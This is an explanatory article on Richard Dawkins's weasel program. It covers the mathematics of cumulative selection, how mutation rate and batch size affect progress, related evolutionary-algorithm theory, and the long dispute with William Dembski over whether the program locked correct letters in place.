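# The weasel program, latching, and the objection that a fixed target contains the answer

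## What does the weasel program do, and what was it meant to show?

The weasel program is a computer program that turns a random string of letters into the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. It copies the string many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the phrase, and repeats the process with that copy. Richard Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist, described it in the third chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a popular defence of Darwin's theory of evolution. The name now covers both his program and any other that follows his description. Programmers and teachers have rewritten it many times, and it has drawn a lot of argument for such a short program. Critics, many of them advocates of intelligent design (the view that living things show the work of a designing mind), said that the program locked correct letters in place and that its author had supplied the answer before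 the search began.

### The monkey and the odds

Dawkins wrote the chapter to separate natural selection from luck. He starts with sieves. Waves on a beach sort pebbles by size, and a hole lets small objects through and holds back large ones, so some order appears without anyone arranging it. But a sieve sorts only once, which is nowhere near enough to build a living body. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, has four chains of amino acids. One of them has 146 links, each of which could be any of 20 kinds. That allows 20¹⁴⁶ chains, roughly a 1 followed by 190 zeros, which is far too many to expect the right one to form by chance.

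Dawkins calls this kind of sorting single-step selection, in which every try starts afresh. In cumulative selection, the survivors of one round supply the starting material for the next, so partial progress lasts. A cloud that happens to look like a weasel is a product of single-step selection. Clouds don't reproduce, so no later cloud can improve on the likeness. Dawkins took the program's target phrase from the scene in which Hamlet teases Polonius about such a cloud.

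To put numbers on the difference he borrowed the old joke about a monkey that types Shakespeare, and made the monkey's job easier. The typewriter has 27 keys, 26 capital letters and a space bar. The monkey has to produce one phrase of 28 characters, spaces included, and each try consists of 28 keystrokes. (Dawkins's 11-month-old daughter stood in for the monkey until she lost interest, and the computer took over.)

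The chance of hitting M first is 1 in 27. The chance of ME is 1 in 729 (27 × 27). For the whole word METHINKS it is 1 in 27⁸, or about 1 in 280 billion, and for the full phrase it is 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Faster machines do not help much. Wesley Elsberry, a researcher in biology and computing, calculated in *The “Weasel” Saga*, on the blog The Austringer, that a computer testing a billion strings a second would need nearly 4 × 10²³ years to find the phrase once. That is more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe.

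But a random string matches the phrase in about one place on average, since it has 28 positions and a 1 in 27 chance of matching at each. Single-step selection discards any matches along with the rest of the string.

### The program, by hand

Dawkins described his program in a few sentences of prose, without code. A patient person could run it by hand with a bag of 27 paper slips, one for each letter and a blank for the space, returning each slip to the bag after drawing it.

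1. Draw 28 slips and write down the characters in order. This string is the first parent.
2. Copy the parent one character at a time. Before each character, draw a slip. If it is the Z, draw again and write whatever comes up. If it is anything else, copy the parent's character faithfully.
3. Repeat step 2 until you have a batch of copies, say 250. These are the offspring.
4. Lay each of the offspring against the target phrase, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and count the positions at which the two agree.
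5. Keep the one with the highest count. If several tie, pick one of them at random. Throw away the others, and the old parent too.
6. If the count is 28, stop. Otherwise make the string you kept the new parent and go back to step 2.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a generation. The mutation rate is the chance of redrawing a given character during copying, here 1 in 27, and a redraw can produce the same character again. The number from step 4 is the match count. Any rule that gives each candidate a number in this way is a scoring function, also called a fitness function. In the weasel program, the scoring function is the match count, which is how the target phrase guides the search.

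Several details in those steps are not from Dawkins. He wrote that the program copies the phrase repeatedly, with "a certain chance of random error", and chooses the copy that "most resembles" the target. He gave no number of offspring, mutation rate or rule for ties. He also did not say that resemblance means a count of matching positions, though it is hard to see what else he would have used. His description does not mention any protection for letters that already match, and that omission led to the dispute about locking. These details can't be checked in the original code because, according to *Of Weasels and weasling* (2009), on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, it no longer exists.

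Anyone who rebuilds the program therefore has to choose these settings. The 250 offspring and the mutation rate of 1 in 27 come from a Python version that Elsberry published on The Austringer. His code breaks ties by keeping the first tied string it reaches. The random tie-break comes from *The power of Natural Selection*, a teaching page from the High Altitude Observatory, a solar-physics laboratory in Colorado. *Dawkins Weasel* (Crouse, 2019), a classroom version, lets students vary the number of offspring and the mutation rate.

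These choices greatly affect the number of generations needed. Elsberry's sample run reached the phrase in generation 41, after trying 10,250 strings. The version from the High Altitude Observatory, which makes only 10 offspring per generation with a mutation rate of 1 in 100, took 1,240 generations to reach a shorter phrase of 23 characters. That is about thirty times as many generations, but the run tried a similar number of strings, about 12,400. The number of generations is therefore a poor measure of work unless one also knows how many offspring each generation contains.

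### The runs that Dawkins printed

Dawkins reported three runs. For the first, he printed the random start, the winner of the next generation, and then every tenth winner until the end. The match counts below come from comparing each line with the target phrase, and the random start counts as generation 1.

| Generation | String chosen as parent | Match count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `WDL?MNLT DTJBKWIRZREZLMQCO P` | 3 |
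| 2 | `WDLTMNLT DTJBSWIRZREZLMQCO P` | 4 |
| 10 | `MDLDMNLS ITJISWHRZREZ MECS P` | 11 |
| 20 | `MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL` | 20 |
| 30 | `METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL` | 24 |
| 40 | `METHINKS IT IS LIKE I WEASEL` | 27 |
| 43 | `METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL` | 28 |

The question mark stands for the fourth character of the starting string, which a misprint left out, so the book prints only 27 characters. The same string has a D there in Dawkins's list of random typing, and generation 2 has a T. The target has an H, so the starting string has 3 matches with either letter.

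Three matches was a slightly lucky start, since only about one random string in twelve does as well. The only gain in the next generation was an S in fourteenth place, replacing a K. Dawkins remarks, "Not an obvious improvement!", and a reader who didn't know the target phrase couldn't tell that it was one. By generation 20, most people could guess the phrase.

The second run was slower. It began from a different random string, and its winners at generations 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 matched the target in 10, 20, 25, 26, 26 and 27 characters. It finished in generation 64, and the last three characters took more than half of the run. For the third run, Dawkins gave only the starting string and the total, 41 generations. He printed no losing offspring from any run and skipped the winners between each tenth generation and the next.

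Dawkins first wrote the program in BASIC, a slow beginners' language, and the first run took about half an hour. When he rewrote it in Pascal, it took 11 seconds. He did not think the exact time mattered, but he wanted readers to compare it with the time the same computer would need to find the phrase by single-step selection, which he put at about 10³⁰ years.

That last figure gives a weak hint about one of the missing settings, the number of offspring per generation. To try 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ strings in 10³⁰ years, a computer would have to try nearly 400 a second. If Dawkins was thinking of the Pascal version, 11 seconds at that speed comes to about 4,000 strings, or roughly a hundred offspring in each of 43 generations. He was rounding to the nearest power of ten and did not say which run took 11 seconds, so the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller.

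### What Dawkins claimed for it

Dawkins did not offer the program as a model of evolution, and straight after the runs he warns that it is "misleading in important ways". The one he explains is that the program scores the offspring in every generation by their likeness to a distant target, and "Life isn't like that." Natural selection has no final target and favours whatever survives and reproduces now. If a lineage seems in hindsight to have been heading towards a goal, that is a by-product of many generations of short-term selection.

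Dawkins then described a second program, which he thought more realistic. It draws branching figures called biomorphs, whose shapes are controlled by nine numbers that act as genes. The computer shows a set of mutant offspring, a person picks one to breed from, and the cycle repeats with no stored picture to match. He wrote that this program is "strictly a model of artificial selection, not natural selection", because the human eye does the choosing, as in breeding dogs or roses. The remark fits the weasel program at least as well, since selection there depends on a phrase that the programmer picked. In his view, a proper simulation of natural selection would need a hostile environment in which a creature's shape affected whether it lived or died, preferably with predators and prey evolving alongside one another. He thought that writing such a program might be beyond him, and invited professional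 programmers to get in touch.

The program was meant to show only that if offspring resemble their parents, copying sometimes goes wrong, and a partial success improves a string's chance of becoming the next parent, then a few dozen generations can produce a result that blind guessing would not reach in the lifetime of the universe. Dawkins aimed this point at people who calculate odds like the haemoglobin figure and present them as a refutation of Darwin. Their arithmetic may be correct, but it gives the odds for single-step selection, which Darwin's theory does not rely on to build complex things.

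TalkOrigins' *Claim CF011.1* (2003), an entry in an archive of answers to creationist arguments, relies on the same limit. It argues that the program demonstrates selection, and that anyone who applies it to evolution as a whole has misread the book. That seems right as a reading of the chapter, but the example can still mislead students who remember the runs and forget the warning. In *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, an essay on Dawkins's use of computers, Bullock (2006) admires the way a mechanical recipe takes the mystery out of natural selection. He adds that this one may have confused readers about selection in nature, which does not aim at "a prearranged target".

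The monkey and the program also need different feedback. Both face the same phrase and the same 27 keys, and Dawkins presents the keeping of partial gains as the whole difference between them. But to keep partial gains, the program needs a count of the correct letters in each try, while the monkey needs only a yes or a no. The objection that the program's author smuggled in the answer starts from the fact that something has to supply that count.

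Evolutionary theorists still use the contrast. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) uses it to build a general account of how things can adapt without populations or reproduction, with examples from long-lived clonal plants to neural networks. Arthur's retelling also shows how the program changes as people pass it on. The target phrase in this version has 23 letters because the spaces have been dropped, and each correct letter is fixed once found, a rule that is not in Dawkins's description.

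A few lines after the runs, Dawkins states his much larger belief that blind physical forces set up the conditions for cumulative selection on Earth and that living things are the result. The program starts with those conditions in place, so it is not evidence that they ever arose in nature. Dawkins relied on biology for that part of his case.

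## Why does selection reach the phrase in a few dozen generations?

Copying is far more likely to damage a half-finished phrase than to improve it. The weasel program still makes progress because it makes many copies and keeps only the best. A short calculation shows how much this helps and when it stops helping.

### One copy

Suppose the parent has C correct letters out of L, and each position can hold any of K characters. In the weasel program L is 28 and K is 27. Let μ stand for the mutation rate. In a post on The Austringer, Elsberry gives the average change in match count from a parent to a single copy:

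μ(L − C)/K − μC(K − 1)/K

The first half counts gains. The program redraws each of the L − C wrong letters with probability μ, and one draw in K produces the right letter. The second half counts losses. The program redraws each of the C right letters at the same rate, and all but one draw in K produce a wrong letter.

The expression simplifies to μ(L/K − C). For the weasel program L/K is 28/27, or about 1.04, so whatever the mutation rate, the average copy is better than its parent only if the parent has at most one correct letter. With two or more, mutation makes the average copy worse, and the expected loss grows with the number of correct letters. At a rate of 5%, a copy of a string with 14 correct letters loses 0.65 of a letter on average, and a copy of a string with 27 correct loses 1.3.

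### The best of a hundred copies

The program keeps the best copy in each generation, so its progress doesn't depend on the average copy alone. Suppose each generation has 100 copies, the mutation rate is 5%, and no letters are correct at the start. A given position becomes correct with probability 0.05/27, or about 0.00185. With 28 positions, a single copy has a 5.1% chance of at least one match. The chance that all 100 copies miss is 0.949¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the first generation has more than a 99% chance of containing an improvement.

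Once 27 letters are correct, a copy completes the phrase only if it gets the remaining letter right (probability 0.00185) and keeps the other 27. Each correct letter survives copying with probability 0.952, so all 27 survive with probability 0.264. The product is 0.00049, or about 1 in 2,000. A batch of 100 copies therefore has a 4.8% chance of containing the finished phrase, and the average wait is 21 generations.

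The same calculation works for any parent:

| Correct letters in parent | Average change in one copy | Chance that one copy improves | Chance that the best of 100 improves | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | 5.1% | 99.4% | 1.0 |
| 14 | −0.65 | 1.3% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 20 | −0.95 | 0.55% | 43% | 2.4 |
| 24 | −1.15 | 0.23% | 20% | 4.9 |
| 26 | −1.25 | 0.10% | 9.8% | 10 |
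| 27 | −1.30 | 0.05% | 4.8% | 21 |

These waiting times assume that the program keeps its correct letters in the meantime, and with 100 offspring it does. About a quarter of the copies of a parent with 27 correct letters keep all of them, and the chance that all 100 copies lose at least one is roughly 1 in 20 trillion. Late in a run, much of what selection does is discard copies that have lost correct letters.

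The waits at each number of correct letters add up to a little under 80 generations from a random start, or nearly 8,000 strings. The last three letters take about half of that time, much as they did in Dawkins's second run. Progress slows because, as fewer letters remain wrong, mutations become less likely to fix one and more likely to break a correct letter.

Elsberry's sample run follows the same pattern. It reached 20 correct letters in 18 generations, once gaining three letters in a single step, and then needed 23 more generations for the last eight. It stayed at 25 correct letters for seven generations. During that time the first letter changed from W to J, which didn't affect the count because the target begins with M.

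Taking the best copy every time matters a great deal. Tom English's *Inconstant constants to edit, not mung* (Bounded Theoretics, 2016) presents a version of the program that instead picks the next parent by a weighted lottery, in which each extra correct letter multiplies a string's chance of being picked by a fixed factor. English used 1,000 offspring and a mutation rate of 1 in 28, and averaged the number of correct letters over 95,000 generations. With a factor of 1, meaning no preference, the average was 1. With factors of 3, 6 and 16, it was about 7, 16 and 25.

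Even when one more correct letter made a string 16 times as likely to be picked, the runs settled about three letters short of the phrase, because damaged copies are common and a lottery sometimes picks one over better ones. By English's figures, the complete phrase would appear in about one generation in 17, but the program could not keep it. English wrote the code to test how well a standard model from population genetics describes weasel-like programs, and the model's predictions closely matched all four averages. The weasel program selects much more harshly than that model does, since it always breeds from the best string, and this accounts for a good part of its speed.

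### Two ways to fail

Setting the mutation rate to 1 turns the program back into the monkey. Every copy is then a new random string, no matter how good its parent was. The best of 100 such strings usually has four or five correct letters, but the next batch inherits none of them. Elsberry notes that this is exactly single-step selection, so a programmer can run both halves of Dawkins's comparison by changing one number. (At the other extreme, a rate of 0 copies the starting string for ever.)

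The program can also fail at a sensible-looking mutation rate if it makes too few offspring. If the rate stays at 5% but each generation has only five copies, a parent with 27 correct letters has a 0.24% chance of producing the finished phrase. The chance that all five copies are worse than the parent is about 22%, so losses are nearly 90 times as likely as gains. The program improves easily at first, because gains are common and there are few correct letters to lose. It then hovers at around 16 correct letters, where gains and losses balance, and would probably need many billions of generations to finish.

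At a 5% mutation rate, a program that is one letter short is more likely to finish than to slip back if it makes at least about 16 offspring per generation. Doubling the rate to 10% raises that number to about 60, because only one copy in fifteen then keeps all 27 correct letters. A low rate reduces the number needed, which is how the High Altitude Observatory's version managed with so few offspring, though it took many more generations.

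Simulations are consistent with the arithmetic. *Weasles on Parade* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009) ran a freely mutating program with 100 offspring and with 30. The match count hardly ever fell with 100 offspring, but with 30 it rose and fell over the last ten or so generations.

With some settings, a program written to Dawkins's description would not finish in any reasonable time. Elsberry therefore calls it a program rather than an algorithm, a word he reserves for procedures that are guaranteed to stop. All three of Dawkins's runs finished, so Elsberry reasonably infers that Dawkins used values that worked. Those values did not need to be finely tuned, since at a 5% mutation rate a few dozen or more offspring are enough.

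### How many offspring a longer phrase needs

Computer scientists have settled whether phrases much longer than 28 letters would need impossibly large batches in the (1,λ) evolutionary algorithm, a close relative of the weasel program. It runs the same cycle, with one parent and λ offspring in each generation. The standard test problem is OneMax, which scores a string of 0s and 1s by counting the 1s. This is the same as counting matches to a target phrase made entirely of 1s. The usual mutation rate is 1/L for a string of length L, so a copy contains one change on average.

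Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt (2021), in *Self-Adjusting Population Sizes for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms*, describe a sharp threshold that Rowe and Sudholt had proved earlier:

λ = log L, taken to the base e/(e − 1), or about 1.58

With at least that many offspring, the expected number of tries grows only polynomially with the length of the string. If the number of offspring, λ, is lower than that by any fixed percentage, the expected number of tries grows exponentially.

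The odd base comes from the same contest between gains and losses. *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019) explains that a copy made with a mutation rate of 1/L has the same score as its parent with probability of roughly 1/e, or 37%. Near the end of a run, nearly all the other copies are worse, so the chance that all λ copies are worse is about 0.63^λ. When one letter is missing, the chance that a given copy supplies it is on the order of 1/L. For gains to keep up with losses, the chance that all λ copies are worse must be about as small. Each extra offspring cuts that chance by more than a third, so the required number of offspring grows only with the logarithm of the phrase's length.

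The formula gives about 7 offspring for a string of 28 bits, 15 for a thousand bits and 30 for a million. It describes how the requirement grows for long strings, so the 7 is only a rough guide. The weasel program needs more than that because redrawing a wrong letter gives the right one only once in 27 tries, whereas flipping a wrong bit always corrects it. But a phrase a thousand times as long needs only a modestly larger batch, provided the mutation rate falls in proportion.

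The total work stays manageable as well. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that when λ is at least a constant times ln L, the expected number of strings tried is at most of the order of

L ln L + Lλ(ln ln λ)/(ln λ)

A weasel-like program does not need a perfectly accurate count. The bound holds even if the scoring function sometimes misreads a bit, as long as the average number of misread bits per string does not grow with the string's length.

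A program needs fewer offspring if it only has to come close to the target. According to *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima* (Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt, 2025), the number needed then depends on the length divided by the number of errors allowed. For a thousand bits with a hundred errors allowed, the formula gives about 5 offspring instead of 15. This is why a batch that is too small makes good progress until it is close to the target, then fails. With a batch several times larger than the threshold, nearly every generation contains an exact copy of the parent. The algorithm then behaves almost as if it had a rule for keeping its best string, although none of its rules protects a correct letter.

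Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt studied a program that adjusts its own batch size, making more offspring after a generation without improvement and fewer after a success. If it adds offspring quickly enough after failures, it solves OneMax in the order of L ln L tries. If it adds them too slowly, the expected time is exponential, because early successes come so easily that the program cuts its batch to a handful. It then gets stuck far from the target, losing letters as fast as it gains them. In their experiments, the widely used "one-fifth rule", which holds the batch steady when one generation in five succeeds, added offspring too slowly even for this simple problem.

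OneMax uses an alphabet of two characters, and the weasel program uses 27. Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing (2016) extended OneMax to larger alphabets in *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables*. They analysed an algorithm that makes one offspring at a time and replaces the parent if the offspring is at least as good. If each mutation changes a character to a different one chosen at random, the expected number of tries is close to e(K − 1)L ln L for long strings, where K is the alphabet size and L is the string length. For the weasel program, with K = 27 and L = 28, the formula gives about 6,600 tries.

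That figure is close to the 8,000 or so from the worked example, but the scoring differs. Doerr and colleagues gave partial credit for a character near the right one in the alphabet, while the weasel program scores all wrong letters the same. The more useful result is that doubling the number of characters in the alphabet roughly doubles the work for selection. The same change multiplies the monkey's odds against typing a 28-character phrase by 2²⁸, or about 270 million.

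### Credit for every letter

All these results depend on a scoring function that makes the search easy. In the weasel program, each correct letter adds one point, whatever the other letters are. Any string other than the target can therefore gain a point through a single change, and the program can find the letters in any order. It never has to lose a correct letter to gain others, and it never gets trapped on a wrong string that scores higher than every string one letter away.

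The advice about batch size changes when the scoring function has such traps. *When Non-Elitism Meets Time-Linkage Problems* (2021) studies a version of OneMax in which the score depends on two successive strings and the algorithm can get stuck. Batches well above the logarithmic threshold make escape extremely unlikely, because the algorithm can leave the trap only by accepting a lower score. In the weasel program, a larger batch does no harm beyond wasting some tries.

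Arthur separates the effect of free ordering from the effect of cumulative selection with a word puzzle. The task is to turn HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time. If any string will do along the way, four changes are enough:

HEAD → TEAD → TAAD → TAID → TAIL

If every intermediate string has to be an English word, one solution takes five:

HEAD → HEAL → TEAL → TELL → TALL → TAIL

The step from TEAL to TELL replaces one wrong letter with another, so the match count stays at two. A program that selects by that count would not favor TELL over TEAL, and could reach TELL only if the tie happened to be broken that way. In biology, the rule that every step must be a word corresponds to the requirement that every intermediate creature can live and reproduce.

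To see how much such a rule can slow the search, Arthur compares two extremes: an unordered case, in which any missing letter can come next, and an ordered case, in which the letters must arrive in one fixed sequence, such as left to right. Both calculations follow a single string that never loses a correct letter. Let p = μ/K be the chance of correcting a given wrong letter in one try.

In the unordered case, any of the d missing letters can turn up, so the next success takes about 1/(dp) tries. Adding these waits from d = L down to d = 1 gives approximately (ln L + 0.577)/p. In the ordered case, only one letter counts at a time, so each takes about 1/p tries. The total is L/p − (L − 1), where the small correction L − 1 accounts for tries that supply several letters in a row.

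With 27 characters and a mutation rate of 5%, the formulas give these numbers of tries:

| Length of phrase | Any order | One fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,100 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 539,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,800 | 539 million |

Finding the letters in a fixed order makes the search about seven times as long for the weasel phrase and about 70,000 times as long for a phrase of a million letters. Cumulative selection is still vastly faster than blind guessing under this constraint, but it is as quick as the weasel program only if the letters are independent.

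The figures in the middle column are too low for a program in which correct letters can mutate. At a rate of 5%, a copy of a thousand-letter phrase would have about fifty letters redrawn, and almost no copy would be intact. The programmer has to lower the mutation rate as the phrase gets longer, which slows the gains by the same factor. This is why the proved results for freely mutating programs show growth as L ln L rather than ln L. With the same adjustment, the ordered search grows roughly as L².

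Arthur also estimates how often a lone string's correct letters can mutate if the program never chooses among copies. To reach the target in reasonable time, correct letters must mutate at no more than 1/((K − 1)(L − 1)) of the rate for wrong ones, which is 1 in 702 for the weasel phrase. The weasel program uses the same rate for both and still succeeds because it selects from a batch of offspring.

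Arthur expects most real cases to fall between his two extremes, with several workable paths but many blocked ones. The few dozen generations in Dawkins's runs are therefore close to a best case, and are little guide to how long any particular organ took to evolve. Even the ordered search rewards each letter as it arrives. The search would be worse if the scoring function gave no credit until all 28 letters were right, because every incomplete string would score the same. The program would then wander at random, with as little chance of success as the monkey, however many offspring it made.

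## Did the program lock correct letters in place, and would it have mattered?

In the program described so far, a correct letter is as likely to be miscopied as a wrong one. For fifteen years, one of Dawkins's best-known critics described a different program, in which a letter that matched the target phrase could never change again. This rule is usually called latching or locking. Dawkins almost certainly did not use it. Whether that matters depends on which objection to the program is being considered.

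### The dispute from 1999 to 2014

The critic was William Dembski, a mathematician, philosopher and leading advocate of intelligent design. In *Explaining Specified Complexity* (1999), an essay on the website Metanexus, he described the program as having three steps. It starts with a random string, then randomly alters all the characters. Whenever an alteration matches the target, the program must "leave it and randomly alter only those remaining letters that still differ". Below these steps, Dembski reprinted the winning strings from Dawkins's first run. He concluded that the program needs about 40 tries where pure chance needs 10⁴⁰.

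Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, tells the later history in NCSE's *Weaseling It Right At Last*. He found the same wording in an April 2000 conference paper and in the 2006 edition of Dembski's book *No Free Lunch*.

In an email of 9 October 2000, Elsberry told Dembski that the second and third steps "appear to be inventions rather than descriptions". He also pointed out that Dawkins's figure of 43 was a number of generations, each containing a whole batch of strings, so Dembski was comparing batches with single tries. He got no reply. Elsberry published the email in *Today is a Fine Day for a Woollen Kettle* (2007).

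A draft paper by Dembski and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, prompted that post by repeating the latching description. Elsberry wrote to Marks as well. A year later Dembski and Marks put a demonstration called Weasel Ware online, and Elsberry found no non-latching version in it.

In March 2009, a commenter on Dembski's blog, Uncommon Descent, linked to a 1987 episode of the BBC series *Horizon* in which Dawkins runs the program. Ian Musgrave quotes Dembski's response in *Dembski Weasels Out* (2009). Dembski accepted that letters in the film "appear, disappear, and then reappear", but wondered whether the film showed the same program as the book.

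Dembski and Marks (2009) published *Conservation of Information in Search* that August with the description unchanged. They called the procedure partitioned search, cited *The Blind Watchmaker* for it, and wrote that correct characters "are ratcheted into place". They did not name Dawkins there, but Dembski told his blog's readers that the page was a critique of Dawkins's example. Elsberry (2009) quotes that announcement in *Dembski and Marks Get One Past the Reviewers*. When commenters at Uncommon Descent (2009) pressed Dembski about latching, he replied that it didn't really matter.

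The same month, Denyse O'Leary, who wrote for the blog, offered a prize for the original code. The Panda's Thumb asked why she did not simply write to Dawkins. In September, someone using the name Oxfordensis sent Dembski two programs and said they were the originals.

By the following spring, Dembski and Marks's laboratory had added a non-latching version, called Proximity Reward Search, to its software, as *“War of the Weasels” article in new Skeptical Inquirer* (2010) reported with some sarcasm. In his 2014 book *Being as Communion*, Dembski finally described the program correctly, as copying the string 100 times with a 5% chance of error at each character and then keeping the best copy. Branch points out that the sample run in that book shows a correct letter being lost, when the A in twenty-fifth place in generation 7 becomes an I in generation 8. Dembski does not acknowledge the earlier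 descriptions or mention Elsberry in the book.

Other writers told the story with latching both before and after Dembski. Arthur describes a 1995 version by the philosopher Karen Neander, who used a lottery ticket instead of a phrase and fixed each number once it matched. Elliott Sober's retelling with a combination lock, in the textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, may be earlier. Arthur's November 2026 paper gives Dawkins's model a mutation rate of 0 for correct letters and 1 for wrong ones, which amounts to partitioned search.

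Arthur made this mistake without opposing Darwin, so it does not imply a hostile motive. Locking each correct letter is probably the easiest way to picture partial progress that lasts. But Dembski repeated the description for years after a detailed correction, which is harder to excuse, and both Elsberry and Tom English accused him of dishonesty over it.

### What the evidence says about Dawkins's program

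Dawkins's description makes no exception for letters that already match. This counts against latching, which would have needed an extra rule. Dembski instead argued that since Dawkins had not spelled out the details, it was "natural to conclude that it is a proximity search with locking". When Musgrave tried to write a latching version for comparison, he found tracking the matched positions so awkward that he settled for something simpler. He could not imagine Dawkins bothering with such tracking in a quick BASIC program.

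Dembski had a better argument from the printed runs, where he noticed that a letter that matches the target in one line still matches in every later line. But Dawkins printed only every tenth winner, so a letter could have disappeared and come back between printed lines.

Such losses are also uncommon. A program without latching that has 200 offspring and a mutation rate of 5% takes about 50 generations, much like Dawkins's runs, and a rough calculation gives about 0.3 lost letters per run. About three runs in four would lose none. A latching program never loses any, so each run without a loss favours latching, but only by a factor of about 1.3. The sample run that Elsberry published on The Austringer lists all 41 winners, and none of them drops a correct letter, although his code treats correct and incorrect letters alike.

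The same printed lines rule out the program that Dembski described. That program redraws every wrong letter at each step, yet 23 of the wrong letters in Dawkins's first string are unchanged in the second. The chance of redrawing 23 letters and getting the same ones is about 1 in 10³³. Dembski had reprinted both lines directly under his description. The lines are still consistent with a hybrid program that adds a latching rule to ordinary batches and an ordinary mutation rate.

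The film rules out the hybrid, at least for the program that Dawkins ran in 1987. In *Dembski, “Weasel”, and Video-Level Evidence*, Elsberry says the close-ups show no character latching in any position. Musgrave adds that the screen displays every string, not just the winners. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because a latching program would never change a correct letter in any copy.

The remaining possibility is that Dawkins changed the program between the book and the film, which Dembski suggested without evidence. Elsberry says he asked Dawkins in 2000, and Dawkins answered that no latching took place. This is a second-hand report of a fourteen-year-old memory, but Dawkins was the person best placed to know.

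### The programs from Oxfordensis

Oxfordensis claimed that one of the two programs was used for the book and the other for the film. A blogger called DiEb analyzed both in *The Original Weasels?* (2009). The first makes 100 copies of the current string, redraws exactly one character in each, and keeps the best copy. The second makes a single copy, redraws one character, and keeps whichever of the old and new strings has more correct letters.

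Dembski called them the best candidates he had received. Dawkins recognised neither, according to English's *Dembski haplessly admits to plagiarism?* (2010), so the only evidence for their origin is an anonymous stranger's claim.

The second program takes 2,969 steps on average, so it cannot have produced the runs in the book. The first fits rather well, since DiEb calculated that it takes 47.6 generations on average, and Dawkins's three runs average 49.

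English argued that it was nevertheless unlikely to be the original. In *Never look a gift weasel in the mouth* (2009), he calculated a probability of only 0.037 that the first program would go from 3 correct letters to 22 in 19 generations, as he believed Dawkins's run had done. For a conventional version, with 200 offspring and a 5% mutation rate, he put the chance of having 12 correct letters at generation 10 and 22 at generation 20 at between 0.05 and 0.06. But the printed lines have 11 and 20 correct letters at those points, not 12 and 22. Repeating his calculation with 20 instead of 22 gives the first program about an even chance of doing at least as well as Dawkins's run, so its speed is no reason to reject it as the original.

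The printed lines contain a small clue that the program altered one character per copy. Ten characters change between generations 10 and 20, the most possible at that rate. Nine change between generations 2 and 10, one more than eight generations would allow. But one of the nine is the misprinted fourth character, which is a D again by generation 10, so the T in generation 2 may be a second error. Without it, there are eight changes in eight generations.

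A program that redraws each character 5% of the time would probably have made about seven more changes from one wrong letter to another over those 18 generations. A rate of 1% or 2% with several hundred offspring would also fit, so the clue is not decisive.

None of this supports the claim that the program latched. The first program is as likely to mutate a correct letter as a wrong one, and English noted that the version Dembski had adopted as the original does not latch.

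### Why a free program looks latched

The best match count falls from one generation to the next only if every copy in the batch is worse than the parent. If the parent has 27 correct letters and the mutation rate is 5%, a copy keeps all 27 with a probability of 0.264. It loses one correct letter but gains the missing one with a probability of 0.0007, which also leaves the count at 27. A single copy is therefore worse than its parent with a probability of about 0.735, and all n copies in a batch are worse with a probability of 0.735ⁿ.

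The middle column of the table uses that formula. The last column gives DiEb's figures for the first Oxfordensis program, and these cover a whole run instead of one generation.

| Offspring | 5% mutation rate: chance of a fall in one generation, from 27 correct | One character redrawn per copy: chance of a fall at some point in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 99.999% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 98.5% |
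| 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 83.9% |
| 50 | 1 in 5 million | 30.0% |
| 100 | 1 in 22 trillion | 0.5% |

The program without latching is easy to tell from a latching one with ten offspring, but with a hundred, a person could watch it for a lifetime without seeing the number of correct letters fall. DiEb (2009), in *The Latching Weasel*, also calculated the chance of at least one fall during a run at a mutation rate of 4%, which was 95.7% with ten offspring and 0.0000026% with fifty.

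The Oxfordensis program loses correct letters far more easily because it changes nearly every copy. A redraw returns the same character only once in 27 times, so a batch of 100 contains about four unchanged copies of the parent, and roughly one batch in 44 contains none. When each character mutates independently at 5%, nearly a quarter of the copies are unchanged.

A perfect copy is enough to stop the score from falling, and English gives a general formula for the chance that a batch lacks one. With a mutation rate μ and a phrase of L characters, a copy contains at least one mutation with probability

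m = 1 − (1 − μ)ᴸ

and all λ offspring contain one with probability m^λ. He applied this to a program that the biologist Michael Yarus had used in a 2010 book, *Life from an RNA World*. It breeds a 63-character phrase with 200 offspring and a mutation rate of 0.0096. The chance that a generation contains no perfect copy is about 10⁻⁶⁸.

Musgrave showed the effect of batch size by printing winners from his own free program, which also changes one character per copy. With 100 offspring, no correct letters are lost in the stretch he printed. With 50, "weasle" (his target misspells the animal) becomes "weaske" and then "weatke". Contrary to what he thought, these losses would have shown even if he had printed only every tenth winner, because generation 130 has the S and the L in place and generation 140 has neither. Printing that sparsely can still hide a loss if the letter is restored before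 the next printed winner.

A correct letter can be lost even when the score holds steady or rises. A copy that loses one correct letter and gains another ties with exact copies of the parent and may be chosen in the random draw between them. A copy that gains two and loses one can win outright. If the parent has 14 correct letters and the mutation rate is 5%, about one in 55 of the copies that match the parent's score has swapped one correct letter for another. Such swaps account for nearly all of the 0.3 lost letters per run mentioned earlier. They cannot happen in the Oxfordensis programs, which change only one character at a time.

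Some of Dembski's supporters fell back on the claim that the program latches "implicitly". That fairly describes what appears on the screen with batches of 100 offspring, but the apparent latching disappears with batches of ten. A rule that protects correct letters would work with any number of offspring, including one.

### How much faster is a latching program?

Dembski and Marks explained partitioned search with a made-up example. The first guess has two letters in the right place, so the search freezes them and redraws the other 26. The second guess gets five more right, which makes seven frozen letters and leaves 21 to redraw (they mistakenly write 19). The search repeats this until every letter is correct. The two guesses are jokes, not program output. Read backwards, they roughly spell "evolutionary informatics" and "listen, are these designed too".

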